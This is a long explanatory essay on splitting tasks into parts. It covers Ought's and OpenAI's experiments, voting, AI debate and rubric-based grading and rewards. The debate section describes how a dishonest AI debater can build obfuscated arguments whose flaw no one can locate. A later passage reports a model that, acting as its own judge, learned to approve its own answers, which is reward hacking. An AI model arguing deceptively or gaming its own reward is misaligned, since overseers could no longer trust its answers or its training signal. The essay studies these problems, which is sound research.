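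Ought's experiment gives weak evidence that splitting helped. Ought analysed 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so it was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for rejecting everything. But Ought chose the thresholds after seeing the data, and other reasonable settings gave 55 to 59 percent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and adding a level of subclaims did not clearly improve on using quotations alone.

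Some failures came from how the experts had cut up the reviews. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the film's characters "kids" and "brats", but meant these as insults to immature adults. The evidence against the claim was scattered through a review perhaps 5,000 characters long, and a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters.

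In another case, the subclaims together did not establish the claim, which was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that he emphasised the film's politics and that he was excited to see the film spread. But he wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this, and the second expert could not show it by quoting the review. Ought expected larger trees to help with cases like these, and its trees were far smaller than those Christiano had in mind.

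### Summaries made out of summaries

A year later OpenAI tried a much larger tree. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, to give it some context on the story so far.

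People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing between its attempts. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours, and writing a summary took another hour. Judging one piece of the tree was more than 50 times faster, which would have saved a great deal of time if the composition premise had held.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. A little over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15 percent received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Its full-book summaries also scored lower than its summaries of individual pieces at any level of the tree.

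Part of the reason is that raters compared each summary only with the text directly below it. At the higher levels that text was itself a set of summaries, so a faithful summary of ten mistaken summaries could earn a high rating. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal, a mistake it could not correct higher in the tree.

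Readers most often complained that the summaries mixed up characters and attributed actions to the wrong people. They also said many summaries missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Others read like lists of events or got flashbacks wrong.

Wu and colleagues thought some of these faults might come from the splitting itself. A mystery novel can mention a detail in chapter two that matters only in chapter thirty. Love or resentment can build up through dozens of remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary, and become the book's main theme. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to summarise one this way. The same difficulty can still arise with any material too large for one reader, such as a large company's records.

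### How errors add up

If a whole is sound only when all *n* of its parts are, and each part is independently sound with probability *p*, the whole is sound with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 0.99, this probability is 0.82 for 20 parts and 0.37 for 100.

Checking the parts again makes the whole much more reliable. Suppose each part has a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty, and a checker catches 80 percent of the faulty parts and someone repairs them. The chance of a fault in each part falls to 1 in 500, so 100 parts together are as reliable as 20 were before.

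Voting is another remedy. Several people or models answer the same small question independently until one answer leads by *k* votes. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> ÷ (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

| Treatment of each part | One part sound | 20 parts all sound | 100 parts all sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
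| A check that catches 80% of faults | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Voting until one answer leads by two | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.99 |

The formula comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks need 1,048,575 moves. Earlier language models that tried to write out long solutions in one go had failed after at most a few hundred moves. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate model call, took votes on every move, and discarded answers with warning signs such as faulty formatting. The system completed more than a million moves without an error, using fairly small models. According to the formula, models that are right 99 percent of the time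 would have about a 99 percent chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error if each winning answer had to lead by four votes.

The result shows that accumulated error is not a fundamental obstacle to splitting. But the puzzle is unusually easy to split, because its steps are already known and each one needs only the current position of the disks. A short ordinary program can also solve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how to find a good split automatically.

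Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. The passage from *Pride and Prejudice* breaks that condition, because most readers who saw only those few lines would probably think of marriage. Taking a hundred votes instead of one would then make the mistake more likely. Voting corrects random errors, but not errors that voters make because they all lack the same context.

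Tests on ordinary questions give mixed results. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) studied questions that need two facts, one to identify something and another about the thing identified. Models did substantially better when given explicit subquestions than when asked to reason step by step on their own. On grade-school mathematics, *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports scores of 33 percent for answering outright and 93.2 percent for reasoning step by step in a single response. Planning the subtasks and then handling them in separate calls scored slightly lower, at 92.3 percent, and used about six times as much text.

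*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compared how GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions directly and in smaller parts. Splitting the question helped GPT-5.1 say when the world's largest coffeehouse chain opened its first location. But Gemini correctly named the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park only when asked directly. In about two-thirds of the cases where the two methods gave different answers, the model lacked a fact it needed, which splitting the question could not provide.

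### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

All of these tests assume that everyone involved is trying to get the answer right. AI safety researchers also want splitting to work when the system doing the splitting may be dishonest. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system defends the code, the other attacks a particular function, and they narrow their disagreement until it depends on which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

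This works only if the honest system can find the faulty branch. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that it often can't. They ran debates between people on physics questions, such as ones about icebergs or a train on a circular track. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was.

They illustrate the problem using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. The honest debater shows that it is not prime with a fast test that does not find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. At least one of these must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the hidden factors. Each half can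 be split again, with the same result. This does not work for a small number like 8,633, because anyone can find its factors, 89 and 97.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worry more about a general method. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then repeats this. After ten rounds with a wrong answer, the chance that all ten subclaims are true is about one in a thousand, yet the debater knows no better than the opponent which ones are false.

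Spot checks help little against this. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 20 at random finds the error 2 percent of the time. Honest arguments can look much like flawed ones. In two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, less than half of the tree already contained about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim for the honest side to win, which they considered unreasonable to demand.

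One response is to require the first system to write out every step of its argument. The second system then points to one step it considers false, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol of this kind in which the honest system can always win without doing much more work than solving the problem takes. However, the full argument may be too long for any system to write, which was the reason for splitting it.

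### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution. One system, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The systems split that subclaim in turn, and continue until they reach a last claim, which a person judges.

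Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime, divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. If neither system can locate the factor, the estimator can give each of these claims a 90 percent probability while still judging that one of them is false. In a simplified game with one round, a prover who bets that 90 percent is too low gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average gain of zero. Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, because it can't locate the false subclaim either.

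The estimator can create a new difficulty for an honest prover by slightly overstating the chance that each step is false. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps and the estimator gives each a 1 percent chance of being false, those chances can add up to certainty that at least one step is false. The prover can then show only that the estimator was off by one percentage point on some step.

The method therefore needs a condition called stability. A split is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. The argument with 100 necessary steps has *ρ* = 100. Suppose instead that the claim is that most studies find a drug works, and 400 of 600 do. Overturning the majority requires 100 of the 400 to be wrong, or one in four, so *ρ* = 4. It would also be 4 if 4,000 of 6,000 studies found that the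 drug works.

Stability also determines how much training the method needs. The number of debates before a useful signal appears grows roughly as *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is the number of levels. With three levels, the drug claim would take on the order of 64 debates, and the argument with 100 necessary steps would take on the order of a million.

An honest prover can win against any estimator if it has a stable split and can answer the subclaims. Without stability, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can still prevent a dishonest prover from gaining on average, but the method also rejects some true arguments. These would probably include Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments, since small doubts about single steps were enough to defeat them. The method therefore protects against obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting the true arguments that are hardest to distinguish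 from them.

The proof also covers only average rewards, so a judge can still be wrong about a particular question. It shows that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the true answers. Training would have to find such an estimator some other way. An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version. The method still needs experiments with real models, and people who misjudge the final claims in a consistent direction remain a problem.

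### Which questions split well

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the important questions might fall into two groups. In the first, the answer depends on every step being right, as in a mathematical proof, and a program can check each step if the proof is fully formal. In the second, the answer rests on many pieces of uncertain evidence, none of them decisive. Their method suits the second group, provided that the pieces of evidence don't all share the same fault. An argument is hard to split safely if it needs every step to be right and no program can check the steps.

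The book summaries also suggest a difference between nonfiction and fiction, though the sample is small. Only 6 of the 40 books were nonfiction, but they ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by the average rating of the model's summaries. One possible explanation is that a chapter of a history book often states its main point, while a chapter of a novel may matter because of something that happens 200 pages later.

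Splitting works best when the connections between parts are few and known in advance. A move in the Towers of Hanoi depends only on where the disks are, and a test for primes can be written without knowing what the rest of the program does. But if any two of a book's 200 passages might be related, there are 19,900 pairs to compare, and more than 1.3 million groups of three. A person who reads the whole book notices that a remark in chapter nine sounds like one in chapter two without going through every combination.

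A defender of factored cognition can reply that this reader also works in small steps, with a limited memory and perhaps some notes, so a large enough tree should be able to do the same. The disagreement is about what the reader carries from one step to the next. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out an argument in a reasonable time that a layperson could check at every step. Some of that confidence comes from experience, which a note to the next person may not convey.

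Letting raters consult the book as well as the lower summaries avoids part of the problem. Wu and colleagues considered this design, which would have let a rater look up the scene in *Pride and Prejudice* and see that it was about a dance. They didn't build it because their models could not take in enough text and the raters' task would have become harder. It would also have saved less human work, since someone at the top would again have had to read parts of the book.

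## Can a judgment of quality be built up from separate criteria?

The people who rated OpenAI's book summaries gave each one a single score from 1 to 7. With a rubric, they would have answered smaller questions, such as whether the summary names the right characters and whether it gives the ending, and the score would have been the sum of their answers. Smaller questions are easier to answer, and a program can sometimes answer them without a human. But a rubric again relies on the composition premise, because it assumes that work meeting every criterion is good work.

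### When scores can be added

Decision theorists know when a sum of separate scores can reproduce a person's ranking of options. Describe each option by its attributes *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub>. A group of attributes is preferentially independent if a person's ranking of options that differ only within the group stays the same, whatever levels the options share on all the other attributes. If this is true of every group, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. The economist Gérard Debreu proved around 1960 that a function of the form

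*v*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub>) = *v*<sub>1</sub>(*a*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *v*<sub>n</sub>(*a*<sub>n</sub>)

can represent the ranking if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) uses the theorem to explain what buyers and sellers implicitly assume when they add up scores for price and quality.

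Independence alone doesn't guarantee that a sum can represent the person's preferences. The person must also rank all options consistently, their preferences must change smoothly as attributes change, and at least three attributes must matter (two need an extra condition). Many rubrics use yes-or-no criteria, which don't change smoothly, so for them independence may not be enough. It is always necessary, though, so a single reversal rules out every possible sum.

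Suppose a new city has an hourly bus that feeds an hourly train. Planners can choose when each one runs, and passengers want a short wait.

| | Train leaves on the hour | Train leaves at half past |
|---|---|---|
| Bus arrives at 5 to the hour | 5-minute wait | 35-minute wait |
| Bus arrives at 25 past | 35-minute wait | 5-minute wait |

The first bus is the better choice if the train leaves on the hour and the worse one if it leaves at half past. A sum would therefore have to give the first bus time a higher score than the other bus time in one case and a lower score in the other, which no single pair of scores can do.

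Independence can fail even if more of each attribute is always better. Passengers like buses to be cheap, frequent and punctual. When buses run on time, a passenger can look up the timetable, so she may prefer a free bus every 20 minutes to a €2 bus every 10. When they run irregularly, she may pay the €2 to avoid a long wait. Her trade-off between price and frequency depends on punctuality, so no sum of three separate scores can represent her preferences.

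Gambles require a stronger condition, which *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) illustrates with health and wealth. The same problem arises with explanations. Suppose one coin toss gives a student either an explanation that is correct and clear or one that is neither, and another gives either one that is correct but obscure or one that is clear but wrong. Adding the scores for correctness and clarity gives both tosses the same average, but a student who can learn only from explanations that are both correct and clear would choose the first. This matters for training AI models because training maximizes an average reward.

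When criteria interact, redefining them can make the sum of their scores a better measure of quality. For example, planners can replace the arrival times of a bus and a train with one criterion, the wait between them. They can also score groups of criteria, which may overlap, and add up those scores. But someone has to notice which criteria belong together, and ten criteria form 45 pairs. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* describes how an analyst can test for preferential independence by interviewing the decision-maker. The economist W. M. Gorman had shown in 1968 that, for ten criteria, the analyst can test nine suitably overlapping pairs instead of more than a thousand groups. However, *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) calls preferential independence quite a strong condition that does not always hold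 in practice.

### Simple sums against experts

A sum that gets some cases wrong can still do better than a person. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared experts' predictions with crude formulas. In one test, the University of Oregon admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 (1 would be a perfect match) with the ratings faculty later gave the same students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, college grades and the quality of the college had a correlation of 0.48.

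Dawes also described doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had recorded did. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find.

Crude sums do well when each predictor points the same way regardless of the others. Good grades, for example, are a good sign whether an applicant's test scores are high or low. The feeder bus example has no such predictor, since an early arrival is good with one train and bad with the other. The sums also depended on experts, who chose the predictors and knew which direction each one pointed.

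In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommend combining separate assessments with an overall judgment. A board considering a takeover, for example, first lists the assessments it needs, such as the quality of the other company's managers. Analysts make each assessment separately, based on facts, and the board forms an overall view only after seeing them all. This should keep a good first impression from influencing the other assessments. The evidence comes mainly from research on job interviews. In the 1950s Kahneman had Israeli army interviewers score recruits on six traits, one at a time. The total score predicted soldiers' performance better than the interviewers' overall impressions had under the old system. But when interviewers also gave an intuitive overall score after rating the six traits, that score predicted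 performance as well as the total did.

All of these studies had an outcome to predict. Faculty eventually rated the students, and the army could see how the recruits turned out. An essay or an explanation often has no such outcome to show whether the sum or the expert was right.

### When the marks and the verdict disagree

D. Royce Sadler, who studied assessment in universities, argued in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) that grading work by separate criteria often gives a different result from judging it as a whole. A teacher may think one essay brilliant although it is not outstanding on every criterion, and another mediocre although it scores well on all of them. Teachers also notice strengths and faults that the criteria leave out. They must then either ignore something that matters or mark students on a criterion nobody announced.

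Sadler took the judgment of the whole seriously, while Dawes's results are a reason to distrust it. If a mark for the whole differs from one built up from separate criteria, the difference cannot show which is wrong. One solution is to test both on work whose relative quality is known in advance. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such work for law in *JudgmentBench*. They had a language model answer 30 legal tasks at three levels, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, such as precision and nuance. Fifty-one practising lawyers took part, and for each task a lawyer either scored three answers against an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

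When lawyers compared two answers, they chose the one that was meant to be better 66.9 percent of the time. Rubric totals were higher for that answer 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. The gap in accuracy looks larger when the lawyers' judgments are pooled for each task. The average correlation with the intended ranking was then 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. On about three-quarters of the rubric criteria, answers meant to differ in quality received the same points.

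Much of this difference may come from length, because the better answers were also longer. The researchers ran 300 further comparisons in which the better answer was the shorter one. They estimated that about 66 percent of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. The three levels are also a debatable standard, because a rubric that looks for legal points may be right to give two answers the same score if they contain the same points.

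*SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, reports a more worrying case. In a Polish study, a model marked three judgments that other models had written for a professional exam. It gave them between 85 and 90 points out of 100, even though it had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The committee had given them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The marking model may have missed the errors, but adding up points for separate criteria also makes it hard for one mistake to fail an otherwise good answer. The survey does not conclude that comparing answers is always better than scoring them separately. On American law exams, a model that compared answers in pairs using a rubric matched one that scored each answer against the rubric.

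### Benchmarks with thousands of criteria

AI developers now use rubrics on a much larger scale than any teacher could. OpenAI's HealthBench tests how models respond to 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it covers seven themes and five aspects of quality. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, count 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation because the right advice depends on who is asking and why.

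*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to grade AI systems on reproducing the results of machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Each rubric is a tree. The top requirement is to reproduce the paper's main contributions, and each branch divides that into narrower requirements until an expert could check one in less than 15 minutes. The trees for the 20 papers end in a total of 8,316 yes-or-no criteria. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and people set the weights according to how much each part matters.

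Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks, from reading the paper to final approval, and one of the paper's authors helped write it. The developers found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the same quality. An expert needed tens of hours to mark one attempt, so the developers had a language model do it for about $66. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with human ones, scoring 0.83 on a measure where random answers score 0.49.

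PaperBench also gives some evidence on whether a subset of criteria can stand in for the whole. A cheaper version checks only whether the code looks right, without running it, so it can miss code that fails to produce the paper's results. For one model, the correlation between its scores on the cheaper and full versions was 0.48.

### From a rubric to a reward

Developers can also use a rubric to train a model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medicine and science, with about 20,000 questions in each field:

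1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. Another model, the judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A formula turns the judge's decisions into a reward between 0 and 1.
5. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely, as in DeepSeek's work with rule-based rewards.

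In the simplest version the reward is

*r* = (*w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*c*<sub>k</sub>) ÷ (*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>),

where *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With a single criterion that a program can check, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

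Suppose someone asks about a sudden, extremely severe headache. The rubric has two essential criteria, urging emergency care and mentioning bleeding around the brain. Advising against driving is important, explaining what a scan would show is optional, and recommending aspirin is a pitfall to avoid. One answer meets every criterion except urging emergency care. Another omits only the advice about driving and the explanation of the scan. Both score 2.9 ÷ 3.9, or 0.74, although only the second tells the patient to go to hospital.

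Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the formula, in which the judge read all the criteria and then gave the answer one overall score from 1 to 10. This version gave the strongest results overall. Compared with training on a judge's overall score without a rubric, it raised results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test, both in relative terms. It resembles the army interviews, where an overall impression was useful once the interviewer had considered each trait. The formula may also have done worse because its hand-set weights were poor.

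A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations helps to show where the gains come from. All the rubrics in it used the overall-score version.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
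| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Since HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy checklists. The improvement on the multiple-choice test is smaller but doesn't have that problem.

Using one fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", for every question did worse than using criteria written for each question. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is a possible standard of quality that the list does not predict at all. The proof does not show that anybody holds that standard, so the experiment is the better reason to write criteria for each task.

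### When partial credit misleads

A rubric also gives partial credit to answers that fail. This helps at the start of training, because a model that never gets everything right would otherwise have nothing to learn from. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) worked out when partial credit does harm. They studied instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". An answer that meets two of these three requirements gets a reward of 2/3, although it has not followed the instruction.

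Their analysis compares a judge that passes or fails the whole answer with one that assesses each requirement and averages the results. Suppose the first judge wrongly passes 30 percent of failing answers. The second assesses ten requirements, is right 90 percent of the time on each, and makes its mistakes independently. A failing answer should get a reward of 0, so the mean squared error is the average squared reward, which is 0.30 for the first judge.

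If the answer meets five of the ten requirements, the second judge gives it 0.5 on average, and the error is about 0.26 (0.5² plus a little for random variation), slightly smaller than the first judge's. If the answer meets nine, the average reward is 0.82 and the error is about 0.68, more than twice the first judge's. Partial credit therefore causes the largest errors on answers that are nearly right. A longer checklist reduces the random variation but not this bias.

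This matters only if missing one requirement means the whole task fails. That can be true of a program, which may not run if one line in ten is wrong, but a city guide with nine correct facts out of ten is still useful. Dash and colleagues aimed for complete success because their test was pass or fail. On that test, checklist rewards still raised scores by up to 11.1 points, so the benefits can outweigh the bias. When the model in training also acted as its own judge without safeguards, its score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent within 400 training steps because it had learned to approve its own answers instead of improving them.

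*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the sum so that an answer gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Under this rule, the headache answer that left out emergency care would get 0. The value of meeting an optional criterion depends on whether the essential ones are met, so the criteria are, by design, no longer preferentially independent.

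Yu and colleagues also sorted the criteria by how to check them. For questions about images, a language model extracted a value from the answer, such as a time or a position, without seeing the correct value. A program then compared the two values. About 61 percent of the criteria in the judge's training data were checked this way, and a language model judged the rest. On 15 tests of visual questions, models trained with this method scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained on the final answer alone. Answers written to fool the judge still wrongly received credit on 18 percent of the criteria, compared with 21 percent without the program.

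Some criteria make sense only after others have been met. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use software tools in long conversations, and their checklists record such dependencies. In one example, a user wants a caption for a van advertisement only if the monthly payment is below $500. The payment is higher, so the model should suggest cheaper options and not write the caption. The checklist item for this response earns credit only if the model has already met an earlier item. The trained model beat a version that had only imitated examples by 8 to 12 points on three tests.

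### True statements in a false story

All these methods assume that the rubric's author can list what matters. Sometimes what matters is how the parts connect, and splitting the work removes the connections. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Mike, who is violent towards Amy. She leaves him and later goes out with John. A retelling that puts the outing first includes only events that happened, but it makes the outing seem to have provoked the violence and so shifts the blame to Amy.

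Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them by a chosen amount. The model then rewrote the events as a smooth story in the new order. The checking methods, which had access to the original text, had to score the true summary above the false one. Guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time.

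| Method | Average | Heavily shuffled | Slightly shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each small fact separately | 50.5% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| Check each sentence separately (best method) | 56.6% | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| Read the whole text (GPT-4o-mini) | 64.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% |
| Check small facts and their order | 65.3% | 69.1% | 57.9% |

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, so its result shows little about how well current models detect such stories when given the whole text. A better model would not fix the failure of fact-by-fact checking, because a checker that is given only one fact at a time will score two stories made from the same facts equally.

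Adding the order of events as a criterion raised the average by almost 15 points with the same model. This is the same fix as in the bus-and-train example, and it worked because the researchers already knew what the false stories got wrong. A check on order would miss a story that misleads by leaving something out or by placing two unrelated facts side by side.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries a more general fix. It splits a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, finds evidence for each part, and scores that evidence against the full claim. Splitting causes less trouble when a claim is mostly arithmetic. A second survey titled *SoK* (2026), on formal methods for fact-checking, reports a system that compared financial claims with company filings and accepted none of 600 false ones. But the survey found no general rule in the literature it reviewed to guarantee that splitting a claim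 preserves its truth.

### Where the judgment goes

A rubric can remove some of the judgment from grading. Once someone has written that an answer must give the time shown on a clock, a program can check whether it does. The 61 percent that Yu and colleagues report would probably be lower for judgment-laden work, because their questions had known answers. A physician or a model still has to decide whether an answer meets each of HealthBench's criteria, but each decision is narrower than an overall verdict and easier for someone else to review.

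Much of the remaining judgment moves into writing the rubric, which can take a lot of work. Chen and colleagues report that the roughly 2,600 criteria in ResearchRubrics, a test of long research reports, took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about an hour each. About 39 percent of them covered things that users expect but never state. Such criteria are hard to write because the author has to imagine what a reader would find missing.

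Models can write checklists far more cheaply, but the quality varies. Zhang and colleagues paid about 10 cents per conversation. In one comparison that Chen and colleagues describe, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones made judges 27 percent more accurate on average. In another, carelessly generated rubrics lowered a judge's accuracy from 55.6 percent with no rubric to 42.9 percent. Gunjal and colleagues' model-written rubrics matched human ones, but only when the model had a reference answer to work from, and someone had already used judgment to produce that answer.

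Like other checks, a rubric is worth the effort only if it is reused enough. PaperBench reports 646 attempts on 20 papers, or about 32 per paper. If a rubric took three working weeks (120 hours) to write, that is less than four hours per attempt, compared with tens of hours for an expert to mark one by hand. A government judging a single transit plan would use its rubric only once, and its planners would also have to know in advance that the bus and the train belong in the same criterion.

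## Who decides what the parts are?

A rubric can score bus and train times sensibly only if someone has noticed that the two belong in one criterion. The framing premise is that someone can make such decisions correctly and with little effort for the whole task. That would be easiest if tasks had natural boundaries where any competent person would divide them.

### Parts that barely affect each other

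Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic account of such boundaries. One of its examples is a building whose outer walls let no heat through and whose walls between rooms let a little through. Thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperatures even out within each room in a few hours, but between rooms this takes days. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the temperature throughout the building.

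Simon calls a system like this nearly decomposable. Interactions are strong within each part and weak, though not negligible, between parts. More exactly, a system is nearly decomposable if, in a square table of interaction strengths with each part's members listed together, every number outside the blocks along the diagonal is smaller than some small number *ε*. Each part then behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others only through totals or averages.

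Designers can work on such a system part by part. An architect can move a staircase inside a station without consulting the people who write the timetable, because they only need to know how many passengers the station can handle in an hour.

Simon's best-known illustration is a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), but if he is interrupted, he loses only the one he is working on.

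Suppose each man has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Hora completes about 90 percent of the assemblies he starts (0.99<sup>10</sup>), while Tempus completes about 43 of every million watches he starts (0.99<sup>1000</sup>). Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Tempus places about 2.3 million parts for each finished watch and Hora places about 1,170.

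The saving is even larger if each part can be checked separately. A safe with ten dials and 100 settings on each has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and a burglar would have to try half of them on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 tries.

These examples show the value of a good split, but not how to find one. Hora designed his subassemblies to hold together, and the burglar can see where one dial ends and the next begins. Simon grants that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thinks such systems are common in nature because complex things evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms. A new transit system or research project has no such history, so its designers can't assume that its parts will separate neatly.

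### One program, divided twice

A task can also have several workable divisions, some much better than others. David Parnas showed this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) with a small program that makes an index. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, so "Birds of Norway" also becomes "of Norway Birds" and "Norway Birds of". It then prints every version of every line in alphabetical order, so that a reader can look up a title under any of its words.

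Parnas divided the program into modules, which are pieces that different people can write. His step-by-step division follows the order of the work. One module reads the lines into memory, another finds the shifted versions, another puts them in alphabetical order and another prints them. A small control module runs them in turn. Every module depends on exactly how the lines are stored in memory, for example with four characters in each memory cell.

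Parnas's other division uses what he called information hiding, in which each module hides one design decision from the others. A storage module holds the lines, and no other module depends on how they are stored. A module that needs the third letter of the second word in line 5 gets it by calling the storage module. The shifting module handles similar requests for the shifted lines, and the other modules work the same way whether it stores those lines or computes them on demand.

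Parnas then listed five design decisions that people might later want to change, and traced which modules each change would affect.

| Change | Step-by-step division | Information-hiding division |
|---|---|---|
| Read the lines in a different format | Input module | Input module |
| Stop keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | Storage module |
| Stop packing four characters into a cell | Every module | Storage module |
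| Write out the shifted lines in full | Shifting, alphabetizing and output modules | Shifting module |
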